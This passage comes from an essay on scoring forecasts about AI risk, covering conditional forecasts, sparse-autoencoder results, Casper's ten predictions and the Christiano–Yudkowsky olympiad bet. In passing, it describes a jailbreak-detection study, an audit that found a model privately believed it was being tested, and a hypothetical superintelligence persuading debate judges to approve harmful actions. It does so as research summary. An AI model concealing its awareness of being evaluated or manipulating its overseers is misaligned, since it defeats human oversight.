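| If testers find the abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 |
| If they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 |

Blake gave the finding a 15% chance and Yael 31.5%, which the researchers combined into 22%. They calculated that the expected gap after 2030 would be 21.48 points, about 1.2 points or 5% smaller than before. (A plain weighted average of the gaps in the table comes to 21.7, which would make the reduction about 1.0 points.)

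If testers did find the abilities, Blake and Yael would disagree more, because Yael would become much more worried and Blake's view would hardly change. All of the expected agreement comes from the case where testers find nothing. A positive finding would multiply Yael's odds of catastrophe by about 1.5 and Blake's by 1.1, so one of the best indicators in the study was about as weak as the 60%-against-50% example.

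One reason sceptics barely move is that a person's current probability has to equal the average of what they expect to believe later. Someone at 0.1% therefore can't think there is more than a 10% chance of ending up at 1% or above. A single indicator could still bring two people's forecasts together if they mostly disagreed about whether it would happen and agreed about what it would mean, but Blake and Yael disagreed about what it would mean.

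The questions closest to agenda forecasts divided the groups even more. These are the median answers:

| Event by 2030 | Chance (concerned / sceptics) | Concerned group's risk, if yes / if no | Sceptics' risk, if yes / if no |
|---|---|---|---|
| A panel agrees that someone has found a theoretical solution to alignment | 5% / 5% | 2% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimate of the risk | 20% / 3% | 6% / 32% | 0.1% / 0.1% |
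| A capable language model provably never describes violence | 10% / 5% | 8% / 24% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

The question about five researchers (Christiano, Soares, Ngo, Shah and Neel Nanda) was expected to push the groups further apart than any other question. Several concerned participants cared about the third event because proving it would require a deep understanding of how language models work, which is what interpretability researchers want. None of these successes would matter to the median sceptic, so even a spectacular result for an agenda might not resolve any disagreement between the two groups.

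Other questions failed because of their wording. One asked whether there would be at least four peer-reviewed examples of AI models pursuing goals that are useful for almost any purpose, such as gaining resources. The concerned group gave this a 65% chance and the sceptics 14%, but the median person in each group would have learned nothing from the answer. One participant thought such examples were easy to produce. Another called the forecast "essentially meaningless" because so much depended on who judged it.

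The conditional forecasts are also easy to misread as claims about cause and effect. Rosenberg and colleagues note that a participant might think regulation helps and still expect more danger in a world where the US regulates AI, because governments tend to act when things look bad. Likewise, a forecast of 30% risk if labs adopt interpretability doesn't mean that adopting it is a mistake, and it can't be used to infer what would have happened if the same labs had decided against it.

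### What has happened since

The 2023 project grew out of a larger tournament that the institute ran in 2022, with similar results. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion did not materially change either side's views, despite incentives to share the best arguments.

By 2025, 38 of that tournament's 172 questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that the correlations between accuracy on these questions and beliefs about long-term risks were all close to zero. Experts did better than superforecasters on AI progress, giving the actual results on four benchmarks an average probability of 24.6% against 9.7%, but the two groups were about equally accurate over all the questions. With only 38 questions, mostly about slow trends or unlikely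 events, the study could easily have missed a modest relationship between short-run accuracy and long-term beliefs. Still, it gives a grader no reason to treat someone's good short-term score as support for their views on superintelligence.

The institute surveys a standing panel of experts and superforecasters. Its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports that by spring 2026 the panel expected AI to have a bigger impact than it had expected nine months earlier. In the next survey, described in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, panellists thought a major harmful event caused by AI was more likely than not by 2050. Many of the questions asked them to assume a particular pace of AI progress. This usefully separates the risk from the pace, but a grader will have to void every forecast whose assumed pace doesn't materialise.

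Most of the 2023 questions will resolve in 2030. The Forecasting Research Institute says it is still an open question how much the results should change anyone's mind about 2100.

### What to record for a pending claim

A grader who can't score a claim can still write it down so that somebody else can score it later. An entry for the claim about debate might look like this:

| Field | Invented entry |
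|---|---|
| Claim, date and probability | "Debate will fail on a superintelligence", March 2026, 90% |
| Condition | A developer uses debate to oversee an AI that outperforms the best human experts in practically every field |
| What counts as failure | The AI persuades its judges to approve an action that seriously harms people, and investigators later confirm this |
| Status | Pending; void if the condition has not held by the end of 2045 |
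| Score | None |
| Indicator | By the end of 2028, debaters persuade judges of a false answer in over 30% of trials on a named test |
| Chance of the indicator | 60% if the claim is true, 50% if it is false |
| Effect on the odds of the claim | × 1.2 if it happens, × 0.8 if not |

The author should supply the two probabilities for the indicator before anyone runs the test, and a supporter of debate should supply their own pair. If the author's two probabilities are the same, the author can't cite the result as evidence either way. An author who can't name any indicator with different probabilities is making the kind of claim that Barnett and colleagues complain about. The claim may still be true, but the entry should say that the author expects no evidence before the condition holds.

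The grader must leave the claim out of the forecaster's average score, and must also leave out the indicator unless the forecaster gives a single overall probability for it. The grader should publish the number of pending claims alongside the average. A forecaster with a Brier score of 0.10 on twelve resolved questions and forty pending claims about superintelligence has shown some skill, but only on the resolved questions.

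A forecast that debate will fail on a superintelligence might never be marked correct, because a bad enough failure could leave no one to grade it. This is why some bets on catastrophe pay the person predicting it in advance. A long period without a catastrophe is also hard to interpret, so the entry should say how long debate has to hold up before the grader marks the forecast false.

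## Judging whether an agenda delivered, and computing the score

A grader can check many agenda forecasts now, without waiting for a superintelligence, by comparing them with the results researchers keep publishing on current models. The grader first needs a standard of success, because "the agenda delivered" can mean that researchers showed a result, that their method beat simpler ones, that developers used it, or that it made AI less dangerous.

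### One project, four standards

A project at Google DeepMind gets a different answer under each standard. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues tested whether sparse autoencoders help detect harmful requests to a chatbot. They compared linear probes, simple classifiers that read a model's raw internal activity, with classifiers that read only a few autoencoder features. Many of the requests included jailbreaks (text meant to get past a model's safeguards), and one test used jailbreaks that were not in the training data.

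The researchers expected the autoencoder features to do better than linear probes on the unfamiliar jailbreaks, because a classifier with only a few features has less room to pick up accidental patterns. Instead, the classifiers built on several features were nearly perfect on familiar kinds of request but worse on unfamiliar ones, while the linear probes did very well on both.

A forecast that autoencoder features could detect harmful requests would therefore have come true, but not a forecast that they would do so better than simpler methods. A forecast that developers would find some use for autoencoders would also have come true, because Smith and colleagues used them to spot accidental formatting differences in their own data, such as brackets at the end of some prompts. However, they thought they could probably have found these differences without autoencoders. It is unknown whether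 any of this reduced the risk from AI.

Each standard is also harder to apply than it looks. Even judging whether "researchers showed a result" depends on what they were trying to show. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) describes a test in which researchers froze key parts of an autoencoder at random values so they couldn't learn. One partly frozen type reconstructed a model's activity as well as a fully trained autoencoder of a standard design. On artificial data with known features, three of four leading designs recovered only 7–9% of the features, though they accounted for about 71% of the variation. So the forecast that sparse autoencoders would find features people can recognise has done much better than the forecast that they would find the features the model really uses.

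A verdict that a method beat simpler ones can be overturned when someone tries another simple method. In 2024, Sam Marks, an Anthropic researcher, and others used sparse autoencoders to remove a gender bias from a text classifier without labelled data isolating gender. It later turned out that deleting gendered words also worked well. Marks accepted that the task had been easier than expected and became less confident that the method would work on harder cases, but still thought the basic argument for it was sound. *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?* (Kantamneni, Engels and colleagues, 2025) similarly found that simple methods could roughly match several apparent successes of sparse autoencoders. A grader who marks a method as better than the alternatives should therefore record which alternatives it was compared with and the date of the verdict.

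People also disagree about which comparison is fair. Marks argued that even a perfect decomposition of a model's activity might not produce better classifiers than a linear probe, so losing to one is little evidence about whether autoencoders represent concepts well. A member of the DeepMind team replied that a narrow loss would have been acceptable, but that such a wide gap suggested the autoencoders had missed the right concepts. Peng, Movva and colleagues, in *Position*, argue that sparse autoencoders may be weak at acting on concepts people already know but are especially good at discovering unknown ones. The distinction is sensible, but a forecaster who predicted in 2023 that autoencoders would be "useful" can't adopt it now to avoid being scored as wrong.

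Use by developers is easier to observe, though it varies from company to company. Smith and colleagues gave basic research on sparse autoencoders a lower priority because of their own results and similar ones elsewhere. A year later, Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) described sparse autoencoders as a valuable tool for characterising safety-relevant behaviour in its models, but said that even a short transcript can produce millions of feature activations, many of them "boring". Developers may also keep using a tool when alternatives need less compute. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) found that steering a model's behaviour through its own neurons, which needs no extra training, works about as well as using trained methods.

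The most important standard is whether an agenda reduced risk, but nobody knows how to grade that because it requires a comparison with what would have happened without the agenda. The closest evidence a grader can check is probably a documented case in which a developer changed or delayed a release because of what one of the agenda's methods found. Even then, another method might have found the same problem.

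### When an idea survives under another name

In May 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a method that translates a model's internal activity into ordinary sentences (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026, *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*). The method trains two copies of a language model together. One describes the activity in words, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from that description. The researchers used the method to audit Claude Opus 4.6 before its release and found cases where the model believed it was being tested but its output didn't mention this. AI agents using the method also beat the baselines on a benchmark that requires them to investigate a deliberately misaligned model.

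Suppose someone had predicted in 2023 that sparse autoencoders would beat other methods at this kind of audit by the end of 2026. The new method resembles them in that it learns without labels, by compressing a model's activity through a bottleneck and reconstructing it, but it has no dictionary of features and isn't sparse. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) presents it as following on from earlier tools that included sparse autoencoders. Kantamneni was also a lead author of the 2025 paper that found little advantage in sparse autoencoders. Their supporters and critics could fairly disagree about whether the new method is a descendant or a replacement.

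The grader should go by the wording of the forecast. Asking whether the new method would exist without the old one doesn't help, because that is another counterfactual. If the forecast named sparse autoencoders, their successor's success doesn't count, but it does if the forecast said "methods that learn to explain a model's activity without labels". Graders have to guard against what *Methodological disaster zone*, a satirical verse about sparse autoencoder research, describes in the line "scale back the claim, change the name".

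A broad agenda can also get credit because one of its parts was mistaken. Researchers developed sparse autoencoders largely because individual neurons seemed to mix unrelated concepts. Cammarata argues in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that this was mostly a misreading and that people can study the neurons directly. If that is right, the forecast "interpretability will succeed" could come true even though the forecast "sparse autoencoders are the way to do it" was wrong.

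Research teams change their aims as well as their methods. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) announced that the DeepMind team had turned from ambitious reverse-engineering to solving practical problems, starting with the simplest methods. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) reported a similar change at Anthropic, which had long aimed to fully understand the mechanisms of neural networks. Both teams were open about the change, so neither was moving the goalposts, but a forecast that one of them would fully decompose a large model by some date still has to be scored on whether it did.

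### Casper's ten predictions

On 5 May 2024 the AI researcher Stephen Casper published ten predictions about what Anthropic's next paper on sparse autoencoders would do. The paper appeared later that month and applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, then a commercial model. Casper graded the predictions in *EIS XIII* (2024) the day the paper appeared. They are unusually well suited to grading because each has a probability and they all concern one document.

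| | What the paper would contain | Probability | Did it? | Paper's points | Squared gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | People judging by eye whether features make sense | 99% | Yes | +0.01 | 0.0001 |
| 2 | Edits to hand-picked features | 95% | Yes | +0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 3 | A cherry-picked demonstration of a useful type of task | 80% | Yes | +0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 4 | Fine-tuning through the autoencoder that beats standard methods | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
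| 5 | Loss of abilities that the autoencoder's training data didn't cover ("passive scoping") | 20% | No | −0.20 | 0.0400 |
| 6 | Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in that data | 25% | No | −0.25 | 0.0625 |
| 7 | Finding and fixing a new bug that wasn't in that data | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| 8 | Detecting anomalies without having seen examples | 15% | No | −0.15 | 0.0225 |
| 9 | Training the model to withstand disturbances to its features | 10% | No | −0.10 | 0.0100 |
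| 10 | Edits to arbitrary behaviours, not ones picked by looking at features | 5% | No | −0.05 | 0.0025 |
| | Total | 3.74 expected | 3 | −0.74 | 0.2226 |

Casper scored the paper rather than the forecasts. It earned 1 − *p* points for doing something that Casper had given probability *p*, and lost *p* points for not doing it. Adding these up gives the number of successes minus the number Casper expected:

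3 − 3.74 = −0.74

Casper concluded that the paper had underperformed expectations, despite its "brilliant experiments". The score depends as much on Casper's optimism as on Anthropic's work. Someone who had given all ten items a 0% chance would have given the same paper a score of +3.

Casper's Brier score is 0.2226 / 10, or about 0.022. A perfectly calibrated forecaster who gave these probabilities would expect a score of 0.104, the average of *p*(1 − *p*). Casper did much better because every item above 50% happened and no item below 50% did, which gives these probabilities their lowest possible score.

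So Casper forecast well even though the paper did worse than expected. The paper gained 0.26 points on the three easy items and lost exactly 1.00 on the seven hard ones. Casper had expected it to achieve about one of the seven, and it achieved none. Giving each a low probability limited the penalty to Casper's own score but didn't make the paper more impressive.

Neither number deserves much weight. If the items were independent, a calibrated forecaster with these probabilities would see this exact pattern of outcomes about 25% of the time, more often than any other pattern. The number of successes would typically differ from the expected 3.74 by about one, so a shortfall of 0.74 is ordinary. The Brier score also doesn't show that Casper could tell the hard items apart. Someone who gave each of the seven a one-in-seven chance would have scored 0.020, slightly better than Casper's 0.026.

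Casper also began to suspect that Anthropic's approach had more to do with "safety washing" (presenting research as safety work to win public credit) than with practical safety work. The prediction score can't support a conclusion about motives. Casper's better argument was that Anthropic kept showing selected examples without comparing its method with others.

### How one verdict changes the score

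The hardest item to grade is number 6, on finding and fixing a harmful behaviour. Casper judged that the paper "definitely" hadn't done this *competitively*, but the prediction's headline doesn't include that word. According to the full text, which appears in the rules of a later prediction market, such a fix is possible and would be "a win", but to be useful it would have to compete with screening the training data. Casper had also introduced the harder items as ways to show practical value over other techniques. It is therefore reasonable to read competitiveness into the claim, but a grader who saw only the headline might not.

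A commenter raised a similar question about Anthropic's experiments, in which researchers steered the model by turning features up or down. The commenter asked whether Casper didn't consider this a practical task or thought that its competitiveness was unproven. Casper answered that the experiments satisfied item 3 but not items 6 or 10, because the researchers hadn't chosen a list of edits in advance or compared their edits with any baseline. Casper admitted that a fair comparison would be hard because sparse autoencoders need so much computing power before the first edit.

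Here is what happens if a grader disagrees with some of Casper's verdicts:

| Verdicts | Paper's score | Casper's Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| Casper's own | −0.74 | 0.022 |
| Item 3 doesn't count | −1.74 | 0.082 |
| Item 6 counts | +0.26 | 0.072 |
| Item 10 counts | +0.26 | 0.112 |
| Items 6 and 10 both count | +1.26 | 0.162 |

Counting item 6 as achieved turns a disappointing paper into one that beat expectations. It also more than triples Casper's Brier score, to 0.072, which is still better than the 0.104 a calibrated forecaster would expect. Changing the verdict on any item moves the paper's score by one point. For an item with a forecast probability *p* below 50%, it also changes the total of the squared gaps by 1 − 2*p*, so the effect is largest for the lowest probabilities. Changing the verdict on item 10, forecast at 5%, would alone push Casper's Brier score above 0.104.

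If a lone grader gets one verdict in eight wrong, as the study of intelligence forecasts implied, a list of ten will contain about one error on average. For a list this short, the grader should therefore publish a table of alternatives like the one above instead of a single score.

### Was the list a fair test?

Other commenters asked whether Casper had measured the right things. One thought the criticism too strong, because it was important to learn whether the method works on a large model. Outsiders could run many of the missing experiments, but they could not run that large-model test. After reading Casper's summary, the commenter accepted that Anthropic could leave other tests for later, but was willing to side with Casper if the company made no significant progress on them within a year.

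Scaling up wasn't on Casper's list, so the paper got no points for what may have been its main achievement. That is a good reason not to treat −0.74 as a grade for the paper, though it doesn't make the forecasts worse. Another commenter defended Casper with an analogy to the stock market, where a profitable company's share price can fall because investors expected more.

Some readers were more critical of the paper than its score suggests. One complained that Anthropic hadn't tested whether adjusting features for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) changed the model's results on sycophancy benchmarks. The same reader found text that was clearly about dangerous AI but barely activated the feature for that concept, which would make the feature unreliable as an alarm.

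Commenters also objected when Casper linked Anthropic's publicity to a policy memo that treated the problem of understanding AI models as solved. They blamed the investment firm behind the memo, since Anthropic had said plainly that much work remained. Casper called this "basically fair" but thought broad claims about interpretable features had contributed to the misunderstanding.

### The follow-up market

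The paper failed to do seven things, but someone could still do them soon. A user on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, asked whether at least eight of the ten would happen within a year. The question, *Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, required public evidence by 26 May 2025, on a model roughly as good as Claude Sonnet. It resolved NO on 2 June.

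With the first three items already achieved, a YES resolution required five of the seven hard ones. Casper's probabilities, if independent, imply that a single paper had about a 1 in 1,600 chance of doing that. A whole field working for a year had a much better chance, but it was still difficult. The market's price was 16% at one point before it closed, which gives a respectable Brier score of 0.026.

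The market would have resolved NO whether researchers had achieved seven of the ten items or only three, so the resolution is weak evidence about any individual prediction. Nobody published a verdict on each item. The market's creator presumed that the threshold of eight hadn't been met and gave people a short time to argue otherwise. That was probably enough to judge the threshold, given the negative results that others were publishing in 2025, but it wouldn't have been enough to settle whether anyone had achieved, say, item 6.

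### Why ten related predictions aren't ten tests

Casper's seven harder items mostly concern practical uses of sparse autoencoders, and several require the method to compete with alternatives. If Anthropic had decided to write a paper about the science of features instead, all seven would probably have failed together.

Suppose, for illustration, that there was a 25% chance of a paper about applications, and that none of the seven items could happen without one. If such a paper appeared, each item would have four times the probability Casper gave it, so item 4 would have an 80% chance and item 6 would be certain. Each item's overall probability would stay the same, but the chance that all seven fail would be 75%, compared with 33% if they were independent.

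Now compare Casper with a more optimistic forecaster who gave each of the seven items twice the probability:

| | All seven fail, by Casper's figures | All seven fail, by the optimist's figures | Effect on the odds that Casper's figures are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent items | 33% | 8% | × 4.1 |
| Items that depend on one decision | 75% | 50% | × 1.5 |

The seven misses give about 2 bits of evidence for Casper's view if the items are independent, but only 0.6 bits if they all depend on what kind of paper Anthropic chose to write. The Brier scores on these items are the same in both cases, 0.026 for Casper and 0.103 for the optimist. A calibrated forecaster's expected score on the full list is 0.104 either way, but luck affects the actual score more if the items all depend on that one choice.

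For predictions that are all equally correlated, statisticians have a rule of thumb for how many independent ones they are worth:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ)

Here *n* is the number of predictions and ρ is the correlation between any two of them. Ten predictions with a correlation of 0.3 provide about as much information as 2.7 independent ones. Nobody can estimate the correlation from a single paper, so the grader has to judge it from what the predictions have in common.

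Casper has acknowledged that the events on a later list, scored the same way, weren't independent. A grader would learn more about how well Casper forecasts this research from one prediction about each of ten papers, preferably by different teams, than from a longer list of predictions about a single paper.

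## Fixing claims in advance through public bets

Casper assigned a probability to each of ten predictions, but also decided afterwards what each one meant. In a public bet, an opponent stands to lose if the terms are too generous to the forecaster, so both sides have a reason to agree on the wording before they know the outcome. Christiano and Yudkowsky's bet on the mathematics olympiad still left plenty to argue about, even though it concerned an unusually clear event.

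### What a bet has to settle

The two sides have to agree on the event, the odds, the deadline, who will judge the outcome and how the loser will pay. The odds also show roughly what each side believes. Suppose one person stakes $12 that an event will happen, and another stakes $88 that it won't. If the probability is *p*, the first person's expected gain in dollars is

88p − 12(1 − p) = 100p − 12

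This is positive only when *p* is above 12%, so someone who takes the first side to make money must think the event is more than 12% likely, and someone who takes the other side must think it is less likely than that. Neither person has revealed an exact probability. The first might believe 13% or 95%, though if they refused to stake $30 against $70, their figure is probably between 12% and 30%.

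If the two people put the probability at 16% and 8%, each expects to gain $4, so both have a reason to bet. In practice, they may still decline because they dislike risk, doubt that the other side will pay, or don't want to tie up their money for years.

### The olympiad bet

In the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), high-school students have two sessions of four and a half hours each to solve six problems. According to Epoch AI's *What will the IMO tell us about AI math capabilities*, roughly the top 8% win gold, which in most recent years has required full marks on five problems.

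In November 2021, Christiano and Yudkowsky discussed whether an AI would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) by 2025. Christiano at first thought this was out of reach. After looking up old problems and medal thresholds, he settled on 8% for a gold medal and 4% for solving the hardest problem. Yudkowsky spent less time on the question and said at least 16% for gold. Christiano published the forecasts in *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* in February 2022 as under 8% against over 16%, with credibility rather than money at stake.

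The forecasts referred to the IMO Grand Challenge, an existing challenge to build an AI that wins gold. Its rules required developers to release the AI as open source before the first day of the contest. When Yudkowsky noticed this, he called it a "foolish little real-world obstacle" and restated his forecast as more than 16% on "the technical capability existing by end of 2025". But Christiano's summary of the bet has both men forecasting what an AI "made before the IMO" would do. These are three different events:

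| What happens | Grand Challenge | Christiano's version | Yudkowsky's wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| A company's private AI, built before the July 2025 contest, earns a gold-medal score on its problems | No | Yes | Yes |
| An AI built in October 2025 does the same | No | No | Probably |
| An AI built in early 2025 earns a gold-medal score on the 2024 problems | No | No | Unclear |

The second case was the most worrying, because an AI trained after July could have seen the published solutions. It would also have let both men say they were right. Christiano later accepted that it would not be crazy for Yudkowsky to claim victory on those grounds, since the two of them "just weren't predicting the same event". He thought he would have given that version a 10% probability, which would have reduced Yudkowsky's credit for winning by about a third.

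Anyone could bet play money on the outcome through Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*. The market would resolve YES if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged that an AI had succeeded. Its creator confirmed that this applied even if the two disagreed, and a trader complained that the rule biased the market towards YES. Others argued about whether a new model's results on the 2024 problems would count, until Christiano said he would judge only by the 2025 contest.

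### Rules written before the contest

Christiano then posted much longer rules in the market's comments, which a copy of the page saved on 12 July 2025 already contains. He would concede if there was a credible public announcement that an AI built before 15 July had fully solved enough of the 2025 problems for gold. He also tried to anticipate disputes:

| Possible dispute | Christiano's rule |
|---|---|
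| Must the AI use a formal proof language? | No, ordinary mathematical writing also counts, but the AI must submit a single proof for each problem |
| Who grades the proofs? | The company may, if its verdict looks defensible, but there is no partial credit |
| How long may the AI take? | Four and a half hours for each day's problems; if nobody will say how long it took and the design seems to benefit from enormous computing power, assume it took longer |
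| When has someone "built" an AI? | When the software and the computers exist and someone has chosen the settings for the attempt |
| Can a company try a hundred systems and report the best? | No, though one system may divide its computing power among many approaches and choose between them automatically |
| What if the attempt comes late? | Give the company the benefit of the doubt for a week, then become more suspicious |

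If it was still unclear whether the proofs deserved gold, Christiano would resolve the bet to his own probability that they did. He said three times that he doubted a particular complication would come up.

The rules were still worth writing. After the contest, the mathematician Terence Tao warned that an AI's result can depend heavily on the test conditions. *Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* (2025) quotes his examples, including allowing extra time, rewriting the questions, submitting only the best of several attempts, and withdrawing silently after a failure. Christiano's rules covered the first three. The last matters less for this bet, which was about whether any AI could win gold, not how often AIs succeed.

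### What happened in July 2025

On 19 July OpenAI announced that an experimental model had solved five of the six problems. It scored 35 out of 42, the threshold for gold. Two days later Google announced the same score, and Willison (2025) noted in *Advanced version of Gemini with Deep Think officially achieves gold-medal standard* that its model had solved the same five problems. Three former medallists graded OpenAI's proofs for the company, while IMO officials graded Google's and the organisation's president confirmed Google's score. Both models kept to the contest's time limits and wrote their proofs in natural language, though OpenAI's were clipped and often ungrammatical.

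Yudkowsky won the bet. A later comment under Christiano's post reports that the market resolved YES, "with Paul confirming". Some saved copies of the market's page show it as resolved N/A, or void, on 9 December, but those copies date from April and May 2025, so the label can't be a verdict on the contest. It probably belongs to a separate sweepstakes version of the market, which Manifold had closed because the resolution criteria weren't good enough for that version.

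Neither company had released its model before the contest, so neither result would have met the open-source condition. If the two men had kept that condition, Christiano could have claimed victory on a technicality unrelated to what AI could do.

*Google and OpenAI Get 2025 IMO Gold* calls the outcome not entirely clear-cut, because Christiano had mainly doubted that AI would solve the hardest problem, and it didn't. He had defined the hardest problem as problem 6 in most years, with exceptions that depended on the type of problem, and under that definition it was problem 6 in 2025. But this was a separate forecast. Christiano gave AI a 4% chance of solving the hardest problem, while Yudkowsky never gave a number, so the result can't reduce Yudkowsky's credit for the gold medal forecast. Christiano was also right only because of the deadline, since AI systems earned perfect scores a year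 later.

### One bit of credit

On the log score, the credit at stake was:

- If AI won gold: log₂(0.16 / 0.08) = 1 bit to Yudkowsky
- If it didn't: log₂(0.92 / 0.84) ≈ 0.13 bits to Christiano

The difference is fair because both men thought Christiano was more likely to win. Based on their own forecasts, Yudkowsky expected to gain 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 0.13, or about 0.05 bits, and Christiano expected to gain about 0.04. They would have needed 20 to 25 similar bets before either could expect to be a full bit ahead. Christiano wrote that these updates are "slow going" and that a bigger portfolio of bets would be better.

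He also suspected that Yudkowsky would want more than one bit for winning, and asked him to publish a higher probability in advance if he did. If Yudkowsky had said 30%, he would have gained 1.9 bits if there was a gold medal and lost 0.39 bits if there wasn't one. Publishing the number in advance would have prevented him from claiming the larger gain afterward without having risked the larger loss.

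A bet can show who forecast better without showing that the winner forecast well. Yudkowsky's Brier score is 0.71 and Christiano's is 0.85, both worse than the 0.25 that a forecast of 50% would have scored.

### How much observers should learn

Christiano originally wrote that an observer who had trusted the two men equally should give Yudkowsky twice as much weight if Yudkowsky won the bet, and Christiano 1.1 times as much if Christiano won. A reader thought these factors were far too large, given how little effort either man had put into the question, and suggested 1.05 and 1.005. Christiano largely agreed and moved his figures to a footnote. He explained that the bet compared a few hours of thought by each man, while observers want to know whose model of AI is right.

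Suppose an observer thinks there is only a 10% chance that the two forecasts followed from the men's broader views, and that otherwise both views would imply a 12% chance of gold. The probability of gold is then 12.4% on Yudkowsky's view (0.1 × 16% + 0.9 × 12%) and 11.6% on Christiano's. A gold medal should raise this observer's odds on Yudkowsky's view over Christiano's by a factor of only 1.07, close to what the reader proposed.

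Christiano was more specific about how the result would change his mind. A gold medal would raise his probability of transformative AI by 2040 from 25% to perhaps 40%, and his probability of a "hard takeoff", a very sudden jump in AI's abilities, from 30% to 50%. If AI won gold without solving the hardest problems, he would raise both somewhat less, and a silver or bronze medal would not change them. A forecaster who writes down such changes beforehand can't easily decide afterwards that the result was irrelevant, and is also committed to a small change in the other direction if the event doesn't happen. With an 8% chance of gold, Christiano's figures imply that his 25% should have fallen to about 23.7% if AI did not win gold.

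Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) argues that the medals were little evidence of progress because the problems were unusually uneven in difficulty. Evan Chen, a coach of the US team, rates the problems on a scale where 50 is "brutal". AI solved the five rated from 5 to 25 but not the sixth, which he rated 50. A Google model had already solved a problem rated 30 that May, and an earlier Google system had solved one rated 40 in 2024, so five of the problems were within AI's known abilities and the sixth was far beyond them. Epoch AI did credit the models with new reliability, since each had one chance to submit its proofs and left no logical gaps in them.

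This argument is about what people learned in July 2025, but Christiano and Yudkowsky had made their forecasts more than three years earlier. They had learned much of the information relevant to those forecasts before the contest. Christiano wrote in his rules that public progress in mathematics had been near the 90th percentile of what he expected.

Luck had a large effect on the result. If one of the five easier problems had been as hard as the sixth, the same models might have missed gold and Christiano would have won. Commenters had warned about this in 2022. One, who had served on the jury of a similar contest, pointed out that a specialised program could have solved most of the 2015 paper but not its hardest problem. On 12 July 2025, Manifold traders put the chance of gold at 45%, so the bet was still close to a coin flip after three years of evidence about AI.

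### Who picked the question

Christiano blamed his first, much lower estimate partly on a tendency to overrate the difficulty of tasks in one's own field. He also blamed adverse selection, because Yudkowsky had picked the claim he most disagreed with.

For example, suppose a researcher makes 20 quick, unbiased estimates whose random errors have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. If a well-informed opponent chooses the estimate furthest below the truth, it will be about 19 points too low on average. The researcher will probably lose a bet on that estimate, and observers who treat it as typical will underrate the other 19.

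Christiano reduced the problem by revising his estimate before the bet, although he thinks that a desire to seem consistent still kept it too low. A more general remedy is for each side to choose the same number of questions from the other's forecasts. Christiano and Yudkowsky tried something similar by looking for claims that Yudkowsky thought very unlikely, so that Christiano could also make some extremely surprising predictions. According to Christiano, they found no "clean disagreements that would resolve before the end of days".

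Yudkowsky suggested three things that he thought fitted Christiano's view of the future better than his own: ordinary programmers earning $10 million a year, the world economy doubling within four years before the world ends, and someone spending $10 trillion on training a single AI model. Christiano replied that he never expected there to be many such programmers, and didn't expect the $10 trillion model until after people had faced the risk from misaligned AI. Looking for a bet was useful even though it didn't produce one, because it showed that two of the three disagreements were at least partly misunderstandings.

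### Why the bet was about mathematics

The olympiad is unusually easy to bet on. Every July an independent body sets new problems, and its graders have well-understood standards for a correct proof. Companies also want to do well on it, so the bettors could expect someone to try. Alignment agendas are harder to bet on because the people working on an agenda usually design its tests, and there is no equivalent of a medal threshold for judging whether a method works.

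The bet was a narrow test even of the two men's views on AI. Christiano listed several issues on which it would provide little evidence, including deep facts about intelligence and whether progress is continuous in areas where many people are already working. He and Yudkowsky were optimistic about similar methods for proving theorems, and there was almost no past trend to extrapolate. Christiano said that other questions would have tested these issues better, but that the two couldn't find one they disagreed on.

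The Manifold market on Casper's ten items came closer to a bet on an agenda, though its resolution settled little about any single item. A direct bet on debate might look like this:

| Term | Invented bet |
|---|---|
| Event | On a named set of questions, judges who watch two AIs debate are right at least 10 percentage points more often than judges who hear from only one AI |
| Odds | $40 on yes against $60 on no |
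| Deadline | A named team publishes the result by the end of 2028 |
| Adjudicator | A researcher whom both sides accept and who doesn't work on debate |
| Payment | The loser's stake goes to the winner within a month |

The bettors also have to decide what happens if the team never publishes. If silence counts as a no, the sceptic can win just because the team ran out of funding. If silence voids the bet, a team that favours debate can protect its side by publishing only a good result. Paying for the experiment in advance would help, and so would a promise from the team to publish whatever it finds. The olympiad bettors didn't need either because two companies were eager to announce a success.

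### Bets on catastrophe

A bet on whether debate works in an experiment doesn't settle whether it will control a superhuman AI. Someone who expects every agenda to fail, and everyone to die as a result, can't collect on an ordinary bet if they are right.

One solution is to pay the person betting on catastrophe first. In 2017 the economist Bryan Caplan gave Yudkowsky $100. If unaligned AI hasn't ended the world by the start of 2030, Yudkowsky owes Caplan $200, adjusted for inflation.

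This looks like a bet at even odds, but it is also a thirteen-year loan. If Yudkowsky could earn interest at a rate *r* above inflation, the deal would pay for him when the probability of catastrophe is greater than

1 − (1 + r)¹³ / 2

With no interest, the break-even probability is 50%. At 2% a year it is about 35%, and at about 5.5% it reaches zero. Someone who needed money and would otherwise have to borrow at a higher rate could accept Caplan's terms without any fear of AI. The bet is a real commitment, but it is much weaker evidence of Yudkowsky's probability than the two sums suggest. Caplan also has to trust that Yudkowsky will be able and willing to pay in 2030.

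Another solution is to bet on something the two sides expect to go differently before any catastrophe. Christiano proposed a softer version of Yudkowsky's suggestion about economic growth. He gave a 25% chance that the world economy would grow by more than 10% a year for four consecutive years before 2045, because of automation rather than, say, recovery from a pandemic. Growth of 10% a year compounds to 46% over four years, while doubling in that time takes about 19% a year.

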